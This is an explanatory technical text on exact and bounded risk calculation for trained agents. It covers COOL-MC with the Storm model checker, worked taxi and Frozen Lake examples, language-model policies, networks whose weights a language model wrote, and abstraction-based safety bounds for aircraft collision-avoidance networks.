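The user also has to supply facts that a tool could otherwise take from the model. For instance, modes can use the model file to calculate a safe upper bound on the total reward within a fixed number of steps, while PyDSMC needs the user to enter it. A mistake like the one in the traffic task can therefore undermine a sound method. PyDSMC has no sound method for returns with no known bounds, as in Half Cheetah. No such method can exist without further information, because an outcome too rare to appear in the sample could be extreme enough to dominate the average.

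A check that infers crashes from rewards can miscount them. The Racetrack model has a variable that records whether the car has crashed, but an example on the PyDSMC download page counts a run as a crash if its last reward is exactly −100. PGTG's documentation gives default penalties of 100 for a crash and 50 for driving through a red light. If a car did both in the same step and the penalties were added together, the last reward would be −150 and the check would miss the crash.

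PyDSMC's traffic runs stop after 100 steps, so the 8% is the probability of a crash within 100 steps. Without a step limit, black-box simulation can't give any guarantee. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate this with repeated coin tosses. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance and 0 otherwise, and no finite series of tails can show which is true. For such a guarantee, a tester needs to know at least which transitions are possible, or a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition.

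In the braking example, the formal model includes the 0.2 probability that the brakes fail at each step, so a model checker can calculate the crash probability of one in ten million without simulating any runs.

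## Exact risk calculation with COOL-MC

The tool COOL-MC builds the induced Markov chain of a trained agent and passes it to the model checker Storm, which calculates the agent's crash probability without simulating any runs. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (*COOL-MC*, 2022) developed it because they knew of no mature tool that closely combined exact model checking with deep reinforcement learning. They are a different group from Gros and colleagues, who tested the Racetrack drivers.

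The user supplies a trained policy, a PCTL property and a model of the task in PRISM, a text format for MDPs. A PRISM model is a list of rules. Each rule gives an action, the condition under which it is available, and its possible outcomes with their probabilities. COOL-MC then works as follows:

1. Start with the initial state of the task.
2. Ask the policy for its action in this state.
3. Look up in the model which states can follow that action and how likely each one is. Add them to the chain and ignore all other actions.
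4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state until no new ones appear. States that already settle the property, such as a crash, need no further exploration.
5. Pass the finished chain to Storm, which solves its equations.

The agent can train directly on the PRISM model or in a separate Gym environment. If it trains in Gym, the user has to make sure that the environment and the model describe the same task, because COOL-MC doesn't check this. Gross and colleagues trained one agent in the Gym version of Frozen Lake, a small grid of slippery ice with holes, and then checked it on a PRISM model. It fell into the water with probability 0.18. Gross later calculated that no policy can reach the goal with probability above 0.822, so practically all of that risk was unavoidable.

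### A taxi that may run out of fuel

The following invented example is small enough to solve by hand. A taxi drives on a road of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, with a petrol station in cell 0 and the passenger's destination in cell 3. It starts in cell 1 with 3 units of fuel. At each step, the agent tries to drive one cell forward or back. Each attempt uses one unit of fuel and succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise, traffic keeps the taxi in its cell. At the station, the taxi always has a full tank of 4 units. If it runs out of fuel between the station and the destination, it is stranded.

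Suppose a trained network drives forward except when the taxi is in cell 1 with fewer than 3 units, where it turns back to refuel. COOL-MC starts with cell 1 and 3 units, gets the action "forward" and adds two states: cell 2 with 2 units and cell 1 with 2 units. Continuing in this way gives six states in which the taxi is still on its way:

| Cell | Fuel | Action | With probability 0.8 | With probability 0.2 |
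|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Forward | Cell 2, fuel 2 | Cell 1, fuel 2 |
| 2 | 2 | Forward | Destination | Cell 2, fuel 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Forward | Destination | Stranded |
| 1 | 2 | Back | Station, fuel 4 | Cell 1, fuel 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Back | Station, fuel 4 | Stranded |
| 0 | 4 | Forward | Cell 1, fuel 3 | Station, fuel 4 |

In cell 2, the probability of ending up stranded is 0.2 with one unit of fuel and $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ with two. Let $x$ be the risk from the start. The risk from the station is also $x$, because the taxi eventually leaves the station and is then back in its starting state. From cell 1 with one unit, the risk is $0.8x + 0.2$. With two units, it is $0.8x + 0.2(0.8x + 0.2) = 0.96x + 0.04$. The equation for the start is therefore

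$$x = 0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2\,(0.96x + 0.04) = 0.04 + 0.192x,$$

which gives $x = 5/101$, or about 4.95%. A driver that always went forward would strand the taxi in 10.4% of runs. Its chain would not contain the station, because it never goes there.

In the taxi task that comes with COOL-MC, a taxi with a tank of 10 units of fuel moves on a grid of 5 by 5 cells and has to complete two jobs, refuelling on the way. The full model has 8,576 states, but the agent that Gross and colleagues trained can reach only 252 of them. COOL-MC found in under five seconds that this agent never runs out of fuel and always completes both jobs.

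Gross later used this task to test networks whose weights a language model had written. One network chose an optimal action in only about 39% of states but still completed both jobs with probability 1, because its bad decisions didn't affect the outcome when starting from the initial state. Another chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but had probability 0 of meeting a stricter requirement, never to carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. Counting good decisions can therefore make an agent look much worse or much better than it is.

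### What limits the method

Because COOL-MC uses only the network's outputs, a larger network takes longer to evaluate but doesn't add possible states. For solvers that analyse the network's weights, Marzari and colleagues note that running time grows exponentially with network size in the worst case.

Gross (2026) used COOL-MC to check a bridge-maintenance network with about 800,000 weights, more than a hundred times as many as a Racetrack driver has. The agent decides each year for 20 years which of three bridges to repair or replace from a shared budget. COOL-MC took 51 seconds to build the chain and calculate a 3.55% probability that a bridge fails.

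The main limit is the number of states and transitions that the agent can reach. Fixing the policy reduces both, but by very different amounts:

| Task | States, full model | States, chain | Transitions, full model | Transitions, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Bridge maintenance | 156,579 | 27,856 | 50.9 million | 227,468 |
| Sepsis treatment | 717 | 717 | 112,821 | 35,045 |
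| Avoiding two obstacles | 1.08 million | 1 million | 118.6 million | 29.3 million |

The sepsis model comes from *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), in which an agent chooses doses for intensive care patients. A patient can reach any state in the model whatever the agent does, so restricting the model to one policy removes no states.

In the obstacle task, an agent and two moving obstacles share a 10 by 10 grid. The million states in the chain are all the possible ways to place the three. Fixing the policy removed transitions but no states. This was enough to make the calculation possible, whereas Storm had run out of memory on the full model. On a 12 by 12 grid, the calculation failed on the 8 GB laptop that Gross and colleagues used.

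Building the chain takes most of the time. For the 10 by 10 grid, it took 52 minutes, while the calculation in Storm took less than four.

The method also requires a finite set of actions, so a designer must divide the range of an accelerator pedal into a few settings. States must be discrete too, so continuous ones need an abstraction. Finally, the policy must choose actions from the current state alone. If a driving agent considers how long it has waited in traffic, the state must include that waiting time. Gross mentions this remedy in the sepsis study and warns that it increases the number of states and transitions.

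If the network picks an action that isn't available, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order. The calculated risk is therefore the risk of the network combined with this rule. In their simulations, Gros and colleagues instead treat such a choice as a fault and let the run stall. In the bridge task, the first action in alphabetical order is to do nothing to any bridge, so an agent that tries to spend more than its remaining budget does no maintenance that year. The calculated 3.55% applies to a real system only if that system follows the same rule.

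### Policies that choose at random

Some training methods produce a policy that gives a probability for each action and picks one at random. The 2022 version of COOL-MC checked such a policy as if it always took its most probable action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended the tool to include every action with a probability above zero. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$, the chain moves to $s'$ with probability

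$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s,a)(s').$$

In the example, the agent picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a particular state with probability 0.2, so "up" contributes $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ to the probability of moving to that state.

Checking only the most probable action can underestimate the risk. Suppose the taxi driver in cell 1 with 2 units of fuel turns back with probability 0.6 and drives on with probability 0.4. Turning back is more probable, so the old method would still calculate a risk of 4.95%, but the true risk is 6.1%.

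Gross and Spieker found a far larger difference in one of their test tasks. They compared the two methods on the obstacle task and on simplified versions of two video games: Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, and Crazy Climber, in which a player climbs a wall while objects fall from above.

| Task and property | Most probable action only | All possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
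| Freeway: returns to the start | 1.0 (21 states, 0.5 s) | 1.0 (272 states, 6 s) |
| Crazy Climber: is hit by an object | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |
| Obstacles: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |

The Crazy Climber agent is certain to be hit eventually, even though it looks perfectly safe if one checks only its most probable actions. This is probably because the property has no time limit, so even a tiny risk at each step adds up to near certainty as the game goes on. A result of 1.0 therefore doesn't show how soon the collision happens. A property with a step limit, like the one in the obstacle task, would be more informative.

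The agents behave differently even where the two results agree. In the obstacle task, 625 is the number of ways to place two obstacles on a grid of 25 cells. This suggests that an agent restricted to its most probable actions never leaves its cell, perhaps because it keeps pushing against a wall.

The old method gives the correct risk if the agent chooses actions at random only to explore during training and always takes its most probable action once deployed. If the deployed agent still chooses at random, only the new method gives the correct risk.

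COOL-MC is much slower than Storm alone. It took 22 minutes on Crazy Climber, while Storm built and checked the full model, with the same 40,960 states, in 0.4 seconds. Most of the 22 minutes must therefore have gone into querying the network and assembling the chain.

### A driver with a poor fuel gauge

COOL-MC can also calculate what happens if an agent receives less precise information than it did in training. One way is to use a permissive policy, which allows several actions in a state. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) designed such policies in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* to give a controller as much freedom as possible while ensuring that every permitted choice meets the requirement. COOL-MC instead derives them from a trained policy to represent missing information.

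Suppose the taxi's fuel gauge gives the same reading for 2 and 3 units. In cell 1, the original driver goes forward when the taxi has 3 units and back when it has 2, so the permissive policy allows both actions at both fuel levels. Because some choices remain open, the result is an MDP, and Storm calculates the lowest and highest possible risk.

For the taxi, the lowest risk is 4.95% and the highest is 100%. In the worst case, the driver always turns back from cell 1 and shuttles between that cell and the station. On about one in 125 of these trips, traffic holds the taxi up until its tank is empty, so it is eventually stranded. Such wide bounds are valid but not very useful in practice. Gross and colleagues found in their taxi experiments that the bounds were closer together when the policy merged fewer fuel levels.

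The other way is feature remapping, which replaces some input values with others before they reach the network. The agent still takes one action per state, so the result is a single probability. If the gauge shows 3 whenever the tank holds 2 or 3 units, the taxi's risk is 7.4%. If it shows 2 instead, the risk is 100%, even though rounding down seems cautious, because the driver always turns back.

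Gross used remapping in the bridge study to look for undesirable behavior. Reducing the condition of the first bridge from ten grades to three left the failure probability at about 3.5%, so this agent doesn't need precise inspections of that bridge. Gross then altered the year input so that it always showed one of the last four years of the plan. The failure probability rose to 7.5%. Training covered only 20 years, so the agent received no penalty for later failures and had apparently learned to neglect maintenance towards the end. Part of the increase could also come from unfamiliar combinations of inputs, such as new bridges in year 17. Either way, the agent is unsuitable without changes for bridges that have to last longer than 20 years.

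### Ordering blood platelets

In another March study, Gross (2026) applied COOL-MC to a blood bank's orders of platelets, which doctors give to patients with cancer or severe bleeding. Platelets keep for only about five days, so a bank that orders too many has to throw some away, but ordering too few may leave none for a patient.

The model uses demand figures from a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Its state includes the day of the week, the stock at each of five ages and any order not yet delivered. The store holds up to 30 units of platelets. The agent can order only from Monday to Friday, in any amount that fits, for delivery the next morning. Demand is random, averaging from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays, and the bank issues the oldest platelets first. In training, the penalty for a missing unit was five times that for an expired one.

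The full model has about 1.68 million states, but the trained agent can reach only about 5,200 of them in the 100 days that Gross examined. This period is 200 steps long because the model divides each day into an ordering step and a demand step. COOL-MC calculated a 2.9% probability that the store becomes empty at some point in this period and a 1.05% probability that it becomes full. If the risk of becoming empty stayed about the same over time, it would add up to roughly 10% in a year.

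The lowest possible probability of an empty store is about 3 in 10 billion, so practically all of the agent's risk is avoidable. For a full store, the lowest possible probability is exactly 0, but this is a poor benchmark because a bank could achieve it by never ordering anything.

These figures do not directly measure how often patients go without platelets. In the model, a single transition covers both the day's demand and the next morning's delivery, so the store counts as empty only if nothing is left and nothing arrives. If patients need 10 units, the bank has 5 and another 8 arrive the next morning, 5 units of demand go unmet but the store does not count as empty. The probability of a shortage could therefore be well above 2.9%. Calculating it would require adding a variable that records unmet demand.

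Gross also asked how often the store becomes empty without first falling below 5 units. The probability is 1.5%, about half of the total probability that the store becomes empty. An alarm that goes off below 5 units would therefore give no advance warning in about half of the cases where the store becomes empty.

To find out what the agent relies on, Gross removed one input at a time by setting its weights to zero, then rebuilt the chain and recalculated the risk. Removing the number of units with five days left raised the probability of an empty store more than elevenfold, to about 33%, and removing the number with four days left raised it to about 28%. Removing the day of the week slightly lowered the risk, so the agent was not using it well to avoid an empty store. This may partly explain why the agent is so far from the optimum, since demand varies strongly over the week and a good agent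 should prepare for the weekend.

Removing the undelivered order from the agent's inputs had no effect. Gross suggests that the agent had learned to infer enough from the stock. A simpler explanation is that yesterday's order has always arrived by the time the agent places the next one, so this input contains nothing useful.

Gross also replaced every order of 14 units with one of 6. The agent orders 14 units in 11.8% of its reachable states, but the change only lowered the probability of an empty store from 2.9% to 2.87%. Gross concludes that the agent orders 14 units only when it has plenty in stock. The agent may instead rarely reach these states, since the 11.8% doesn't measure how often it is in them.

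### In what sense the answers are exact

The results contain no sampling error, but they can contain numerical error, because value iteration can stop too early and computers round numbers. In *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Hartmanns (2021) built a small Markov chain in which the probability of reaching a certain state is $\frac{1}{2} + 10^{-18}$, and used several model checkers to test whether it is at most $\frac{1}{2}$. Storm wrongly returned "true", both with its default settings and with its option for sound methods. Sound methods approach the true value from below and above until the gap is small enough, but rounding still removes a difference of $10^{-18}$.

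Storm returned the correct result only when it calculated with exact fractions. For the taxi, this would give 5/101 instead of 0.0495. However, Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* that value iteration is inefficient with exact fractions because they become very long, so Storm uses other methods for exact results. According to Hartmanns, exact methods work only for relatively small models.

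For larger models, Hartmanns rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value always stays between them. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) formally proves that the program itself is correct, including its rounding. Earlier proofs covered only the method on paper. The previous program for expected rewards in the model checker mcsta failed to converge on some inputs.

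For most of the agents here, such errors are far too small to matter. The platelet results don't depend on a stopping rule, because a property limited to 200 steps takes exactly 200 rounds of calculation. Numerical error matters when a safety claim involves extremely small probabilities or the result is very close to the permitted limit.

Errors in the model can be much larger. If traffic holds the taxi up with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, the risk for the same driver is 12.4% instead of 4.95%. Gross warns that the bridge study uses artificial probabilities for how fast bridges deteriorate, so its failure rates should not be taken at face value. The sepsis agent has a survival probability of 87.51%, the highest possible in its model, but the model sorts patients treated between 2001 and 2012 into 716 typical conditions. Its developers say nobody should use it to guide medical practice.

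An exact result also covers only the property that the user wrote down. Gross tested six networks that had weights written by a language model and completed two taxi jobs with probability 1. When the task required a third job, four still succeeded with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. The first check could not have revealed this difference because it ended when the taxi completed its second job.

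## Language models as the decision-makers

COOL-MC needs only a policy's action for each state, so the policy doesn't have to be a small trained network. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends the tool to let language models choose the actions. A language model is a large neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The extended tool queries the model for an action in each reachable state and otherwise works as before.

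### A policy in three parts

A language model takes in text and produces text, while the task consists of numbers and a fixed set of actions. The policy therefore has three parts:

1. An encoder $I$ turns the state $s$ into a prompt.
2. The language model $f$ replies to the prompt.
3. A parser $O$ looks for a valid action in the reply. If it finds none, it can use a default action.

Together they form the policy $\pi(s) = O(f(I(s)))$. In Frozen Lake, for example, the prompt describes the icy grid, lists the holes, and gives the chance of slipping and the agent's current cell. The model must reply with one of four directions and nothing else.

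The calculated probability applies to all three parts together, because the chain contains only the final actions. The taxi task shows how much the two parts other than the model matter. Its prompt gives the taxi's position and fuel but leaves out the passengers. It offers only the four driving directions and sets no goal except to avoid running out of fuel, so even an excellent model would have no reason to pick anyone up.

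The parser can also make a model look better than it is. DeepSeek-R1 gave two invalid replies in a taxi chain of only six states, yet the taxi never ran out of fuel. The default action may be partly responsible. Rewording the prompt or changing the default action creates a new policy, which must be checked again.

### Small local models on three tasks

Gross and colleagues tested open models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion weights on a single computer with a laptop processor. These models' scores do not show how the models of late 2026 would perform, because those are far more capable. The study is useful for its method and as an example of how results can be misread.

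Each property concerns one bad event: running out of fuel, falling into the water, or going bankrupt in a simplified stock market, where a trader buys, sells or holds to try to turn a capital of 5 into 50. The table gives the calculated probability of each event and the time taken to build and solve the chain. The last row gives the results for a network trained for each task by deep Q-learning.

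| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls in | Stock market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (34 s) | 0.98 (4.2 h) | No result after 5 h |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (13 s) | 0.97 (13 s) | 0.15 (11 min) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (21 s) | 0.96 (14 s) | 0 (2 min) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (7 s) | 0.96 (3 s) | 0 (10 s) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (5 s) | 0 (0.5 s) | 0 (8 s) |
| Trained network | 0 (5 s) | 0.18 (under 1 s) | 0 (under 1 s) |

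The published table has a 0 for DeepSeek-R1 in the stock market, but that run timed out, so the 0 is not a result. The study also introduces Llama 3.1 but gives no results for it.

In Frozen Lake, an agent that picks directions at random falls into a hole with probability 0.986, so four of the five models were hardly better than chance. The task is hard because the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The cell below the start has a hole to its right, and an agent that heads down from there towards the goal slips into it with probability one third. The safe choice is left, into the edge of the grid, because the agent can then only stay put or slip up or down. The prompts asked only for the name of the action, so most of the models had no room to work this out.

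Mistral's agent never reaches the goal, even though its 0 looks like the best result in the column. Its chain has four states and ten transitions. The only policy that produces such a chain is going up in every cell of the top row, which makes the agent slide back and forth along the upper edge forever.

The zeros in the other two tasks should be read with the same caution. Gemma 3 kept its taxi fuelled, but its prompt didn't mention passengers, whereas the trained taxi completed both of its jobs. In the stock market task, a trader that always holds can't go bankrupt. Mistral and Gemma 3n produced chains of the same size in this task, so they may have followed the same simple rule. Calculating the probability of reaching a capital of 50 would have distinguished the models that traded well from those that did nothing.

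The language model's replies take up most of the running time. DeepSeek-R1 was the smallest model but by far the slowest, probably because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. It needed about 15 minutes per state in Frozen Lake, while Llama 3.2 needed about one second per state in the stock market task. The grid with two moving obstacles has a million reachable states. Checking it took 52 minutes with the small trained network, but would take more than 11 days at Llama 3.2's speed and 28 years at DeepSeek-R1's.

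### Fixed seeds and sampled replies

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to different actions. COOL-MC records one action per state, so Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices. The result holds for that seed, and another seed could produce a different policy with a different risk.

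Most deployed agents sample their replies without a fixed seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with probability 0.202, asks a question with probability 0.142 and denies the request with probability 0.019. Checking only the most probable action would miss the denials, but an agent that faced the same choice 50 times would have about a 62% chance of denying at least one request.

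Setting the temperature to zero makes the software pick the most probable token every time, but it does not guarantee identical replies. A server processes many users' prompts together in a batch. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the composition of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference in rounding is enough to change which one the software picks. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature zero, GPT-4o mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth. It also cites evidence that models on a local machine can give repeatable replies if one controls the seed, the batch size and the other settings. Requiring fixed replies is therefore realistic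 for small local models, but much harder to satisfy for a model available only as a cloud service.

A better solution is to put the probability of every action into the chain, as Gross and Spieker did for trained networks. In 2025, Gross and colleagues could not do this because Ollama, the program they used to run the models, didn't provide token probabilities. Ollama now provides them, and its API documentation, *api* (2025), lists an option that returns up to 20 of the most probable tokens at each position.

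If the model replies with one word, these probabilities are enough to calculate, or at least bound, the probability of each action. But if the model reasons first, the probability of an action is a sum over every text that could precede it, which is too large to compute in practice. Hydari and Iqbal count about $10^{94}$ possible texts of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The only practical option is to ask the model the same question many times and estimate the probabilities from its answers, which brings back the sampling error that exact calculation was meant to avoid.

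### What history and tools add

The models in the study had no memory of earlier steps, because each prompt contained only the current state. This doesn't make the tasks harder to solve, since for properties such as "eventually" and "until" some memoryless policy always does as well as the best policy with memory. But the results describe only memoryless agents. An agent that could read its own history might notice that it had been sliding along the top row for 50 steps and try another direction, but the results don't show whether it would then reach the goal or fall into a hole.

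To check an agent with memory, the state has to include everything it remembers. Suppose each Frozen Lake prompt listed all the cells visited so far. A move has up to three outcomes, so there are up to $3^n$ different histories after $n$ steps:

| Steps remembered | Possible histories | Time at one second per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 second |
| 10 | 59,049 | 16 hours |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 110 years |

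If the agent also samples its actions and the history records them, each step can add 12 combinations of action and outcome instead of three, so ten steps can produce up to 62 billion histories. An agent that remembers only its previous cell needs far fewer states, at most 80, because it can have reached each cell from at most five cells, including that cell itself. Designers therefore have a reason to limit the memory of an agent they want to check.

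Tools raise a different problem for exact checking. Hydari and Iqbal define a deployed agent's state to include its conversation history, retrieved documents and available tools, as well as the state of outside systems such as files and databases. An exact check would need a probability for every answer a tool could return. These probabilities are easy to write down for a slippery grid of 16 cells, but nobody has them for a web search.

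*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. The verified systems handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, and none of the studies applied model checking to tasks with hundreds of actions, such as software repair. Only one study used a probabilistic model.

That study, *ProbGuard* (2025), learns a Markov chain from recordings of the agent at work. It makes no assumption about how the agent chooses its actions, so it also works on agents that give random replies, have memory or use tools. However, its results are inexact, because the chain is estimated from a limited number of runs and the user has to decide which situations count as the same state. If the agent behaves differently in two situations that share a state, the chain averages over the difference. In driving tests, the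 method warned of violations up to about 16 seconds ahead without false alarms. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low, partly because it comes from a single study.

### Networks whose weights a language model wrote

Asking a language model for every action is slow and hard to repeat. Both problems disappear if the model writes the weights of a small network once and that network makes the decisions. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) traces the name of this technique, weight-space programming, to a blog post that MIT researchers published on 2 November 2026. In one of their experiments, GPT-6 Astra repaired a failing driving policy by changing 3.5% of its weights.

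The technique works because a network can express a rule exactly. Let $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ be a hidden unit's output, the larger of $z$ and 0. For a whole number such as the fuel level,

$$\mathrm{relu}(fuel - 3) - \mathrm{relu}(fuel - 4)$$

is 1 if the taxi has at least 4 units of fuel and 0 if it has less. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are two such tests, $\mathrm{relu}(g_1 + g_2 - 1)$ is 1 only if both are met. A language model can therefore decide on a rule in words and translate it into numbers without any training runs.

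Gross combined this with model checking, in three steps:

1. The language model receives the PRISM model of the task, the required property and the size of the network. It writes all the weights and lists 5 to 20 sample states with the action it intends for each. A program runs the network on these states and asks for corrections if the actions differ.
2. Storm calculates the optimal actions for every state. The language model sees where its network deviates from them and edits the weights. This step is optional.
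3. COOL-MC calculates the probability of the property. If it misses the required bound, the language model receives the result with examples of the network's decisions and edits the weights again.

Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, each wrote the weights of three networks per task for Frozen Lake, the taxi with two jobs and the stock market. This time the properties were about success, so an idle agent would have failed. All 18 networks reached the best possible probability after the first step, which was 0.822 in Frozen Lake and 1 in the other two tasks. The 2025 language models that fell into the water with probability 0.96 or more can have reached the goal in at most 4% of runs. The comparison doesn't show that writing weights is better than choosing actions directly, because the newer language models are much stronger and also received the complete formal model.

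The stricter requirement was that the taxi never carry a passenger when it has less than 4 units of fuel. All six runs also ended with a network that met this requirement with probability 1. However, four of the six taxi networks written without the requirement already met it, so it wasn't a demanding test.

There is much less evidence that model-checking feedback can repair a bad network. It did so in only one of the 24 runs, where one round of feedback was enough after the second step had made the network break the fuel requirement. The second step also has limited practical value, because Storm must first find the optimal actions for every state, and those actions already form an optimal policy.

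Many of the language models' errors were clerical. Of their 95 answers, 40 had the wrong shape, usually because a table of weights had 30 to 34 rows instead of the required 32. The program caught these errors before model checking. Gross also cautions that the tasks are small and publicly available, so the language models may have seen them or their solutions in training.

Once written, a network always gives the same action for the same state, as an ordinary program would, so anyone can repeat the check and get the same result. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found that networks written for unpublished games were in effect programs in network form and played no better than the Python programs the same language models wrote. In principle, COOL-MC could check the Python programs just as well.

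The technique is also limited to small networks for now. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks of reading, repairing and writing weights. The best models could write working control policies but could not yet patch other language models. A network written by a language model can replace a language-model agent where a few numbers describe the state, as in the taxi task, but not where the agent must read documents or use tools.

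## Aircraft collision avoidance: risk bounds over continuous states

COOL-MC goes through an agent's reachable states one by one, so there must be finitely many of them. An aircraft's altitude and climb rate can take any value within a range, and no program can query a neural network at infinitely many points. Researchers therefore use an abstraction, which groups the states into finitely many regions and gives each region a single risk value. The calculation must be an over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything the agent could do from any point in the region, and usually for some things it could not do. The result is an upper bound, so the true risk may be lower but not higher.

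*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) calculates such bounds for neural networks that advise an aircraft to climb or descend when another one comes too close. The networks are loosely modelled on ACAS X, the newer of two families of collision avoidance systems that regulators have accepted. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that ACAS X picks its advice from a large table, which its developers computed by solving an MDP. A network trained to imitate such a table needs only about a thousandth of the storage, but testing the network at many points can't prove that its advice is sensible at the points in between.

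### From states to cells

The method divides the state space into box-shaped cells and calculates a risk for each cell $c$:

1. A network verifier, which can cover a whole range of inputs at once, finds every action that the network could choose somewhere in the cell. Call this set of actions $A_c$.
2. For each of these actions, the model gives a few chance outcomes with probabilities $p_i$. Moving the whole cell according to outcome $i$ gives a landing area, which may overlap several cells. Call them $C_i$.
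3. The calculation assumes that each outcome leads to the riskiest cell in $C_i$, and that the network picks the riskiest action in $A_c$.

The risk of the cell is therefore

$$r(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i} r(c').$$

This is the reachability equation for an induced Markov chain with two maxima added. Cells that overlap the unsafe region get a risk of 1, and the program recalculates the others until their values converge.

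Katz and colleagues explain the method with a slippery square world that has a pit in the middle. A move goes as intended with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Take a cell whose riskiest reachable neighbours have risks of 0.1 above, 0.3 to the right, 0 to the left and 1 below, where the pit is. The two actions "up" and "right" then give

$$\text{up: } 0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times (0.3 + 0 + 1) = 0.20,$$

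$$\text{right: } 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times (0.1 + 0 + 1) = 0.32.$$

If the verifier finds both actions possible in the cell, the cell's risk is 0.32, even if the network goes right only in a thin strip along one edge.

The result is never lower than the true risk. From any point in the cell, the network's action is one of those in $A_c$ and the agent lands in one of the cells in $C_i$, and the calculation uses the worst action and the worst cell.

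### Why the bound is too high and how to lower it

The slippery cell shows one reason the bound can exceed the true risk. The calculation treats every action in $A_c$ as possible everywhere in the cell, so it uses the 0.32 for going right even at points where the network goes up.

The other source is the assumption about landing, which can cause large errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose another aircraft is 100 to 150 feet above and the gap grows by 10 feet a second. With cells 50 feet high, the landing area after one second runs from 110 to 160 feet and overlaps two cells. The nearer cell is riskier, so the calculation treats the aircraft as still being in the cell where it started. After 40 seconds the real gap has grown by 400 feet, but the calculated gap hasn't grown at all. With cells 5 feet high, the calculation would correctly move the aircraft two cells further away each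 second.

Small cells therefore give better bounds, but making all of them small takes a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues split cells only where it helps, in two rounds. In the first, before the risk calculation, they start with a single cell that covers everything and use the verifier to find which actions are possible in it. If there is more than one, they split the cell and check each part the same way, down to a minimum size. Large areas where the network always gives the same advice remain single cells, and the small cells lie along the borders where the advice changes.

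To save calls to the verifier, the program first runs the network at the corners of each cell. If the advice differs between corners, the program can split the cell immediately, and only in the directions where the advice changes. For the full aircraft model this took 11 minutes, compared with 42 minutes when every split halved the cell in all directions and an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid.

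The second round takes place during the risk calculation and uses state abstraction, which keeps a fine resolution only where the risk varies. The program splits a cell if the cells in one of its landing areas differ in risk by more than a set threshold, or if the possible actions in the cell differ too much in risk.

Katz and colleagues measured the effect on a reduced version of the aircraft problem, in which the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second. The bound is for the riskiest situation 40 seconds before the aircraft come close:

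| Splitting during the risk calculation | Cells | Time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 3 min | 1.0 |
| Landing risks, threshold 0.5 | 690,000 | 4 min | 1.0 |
| Landing risks, threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 9 min | 0.372 |
| Landing risks, threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 min | 0.0305 |
| Landing and action risks, threshold 0.005 | 12 million | 106 min | 0.0268 |

All five rows describe the same networks, so the true risk is the same in each. A bound of 1.0 is therefore not evidence that a network is dangerous, because coarse cells alone can produce it. Most of the excess in the bound came from the assumption about landing. Splitting cells by action as well quadrupled the time and lowered the bound by only an eighth, probably because the first round had already dealt with most of the cells where several actions were possible. A uniform grid at the smallest cell size would have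 needed 236 million cells.

### The aircraft model

A near mid-air collision is an event in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In the full model, the state consists of five quantities:

- the altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own, up to 8,000 feet above or below;
- the climb or descent rates of both aircraft, up to 100 feet per second;
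- the time until the horizontal distance falls below 500 feet, from 40 seconds down to zero;
- the previous advisory.

There are nine advisories. One means "clear of conflict", and the others range from "do not climb" to "strengthen the descent to at least 2,500 feet per minute". A separate network handles each previous advisory. Each network has four inputs, five hidden layers of 25 units and nine outputs, one for each possible next advisory.

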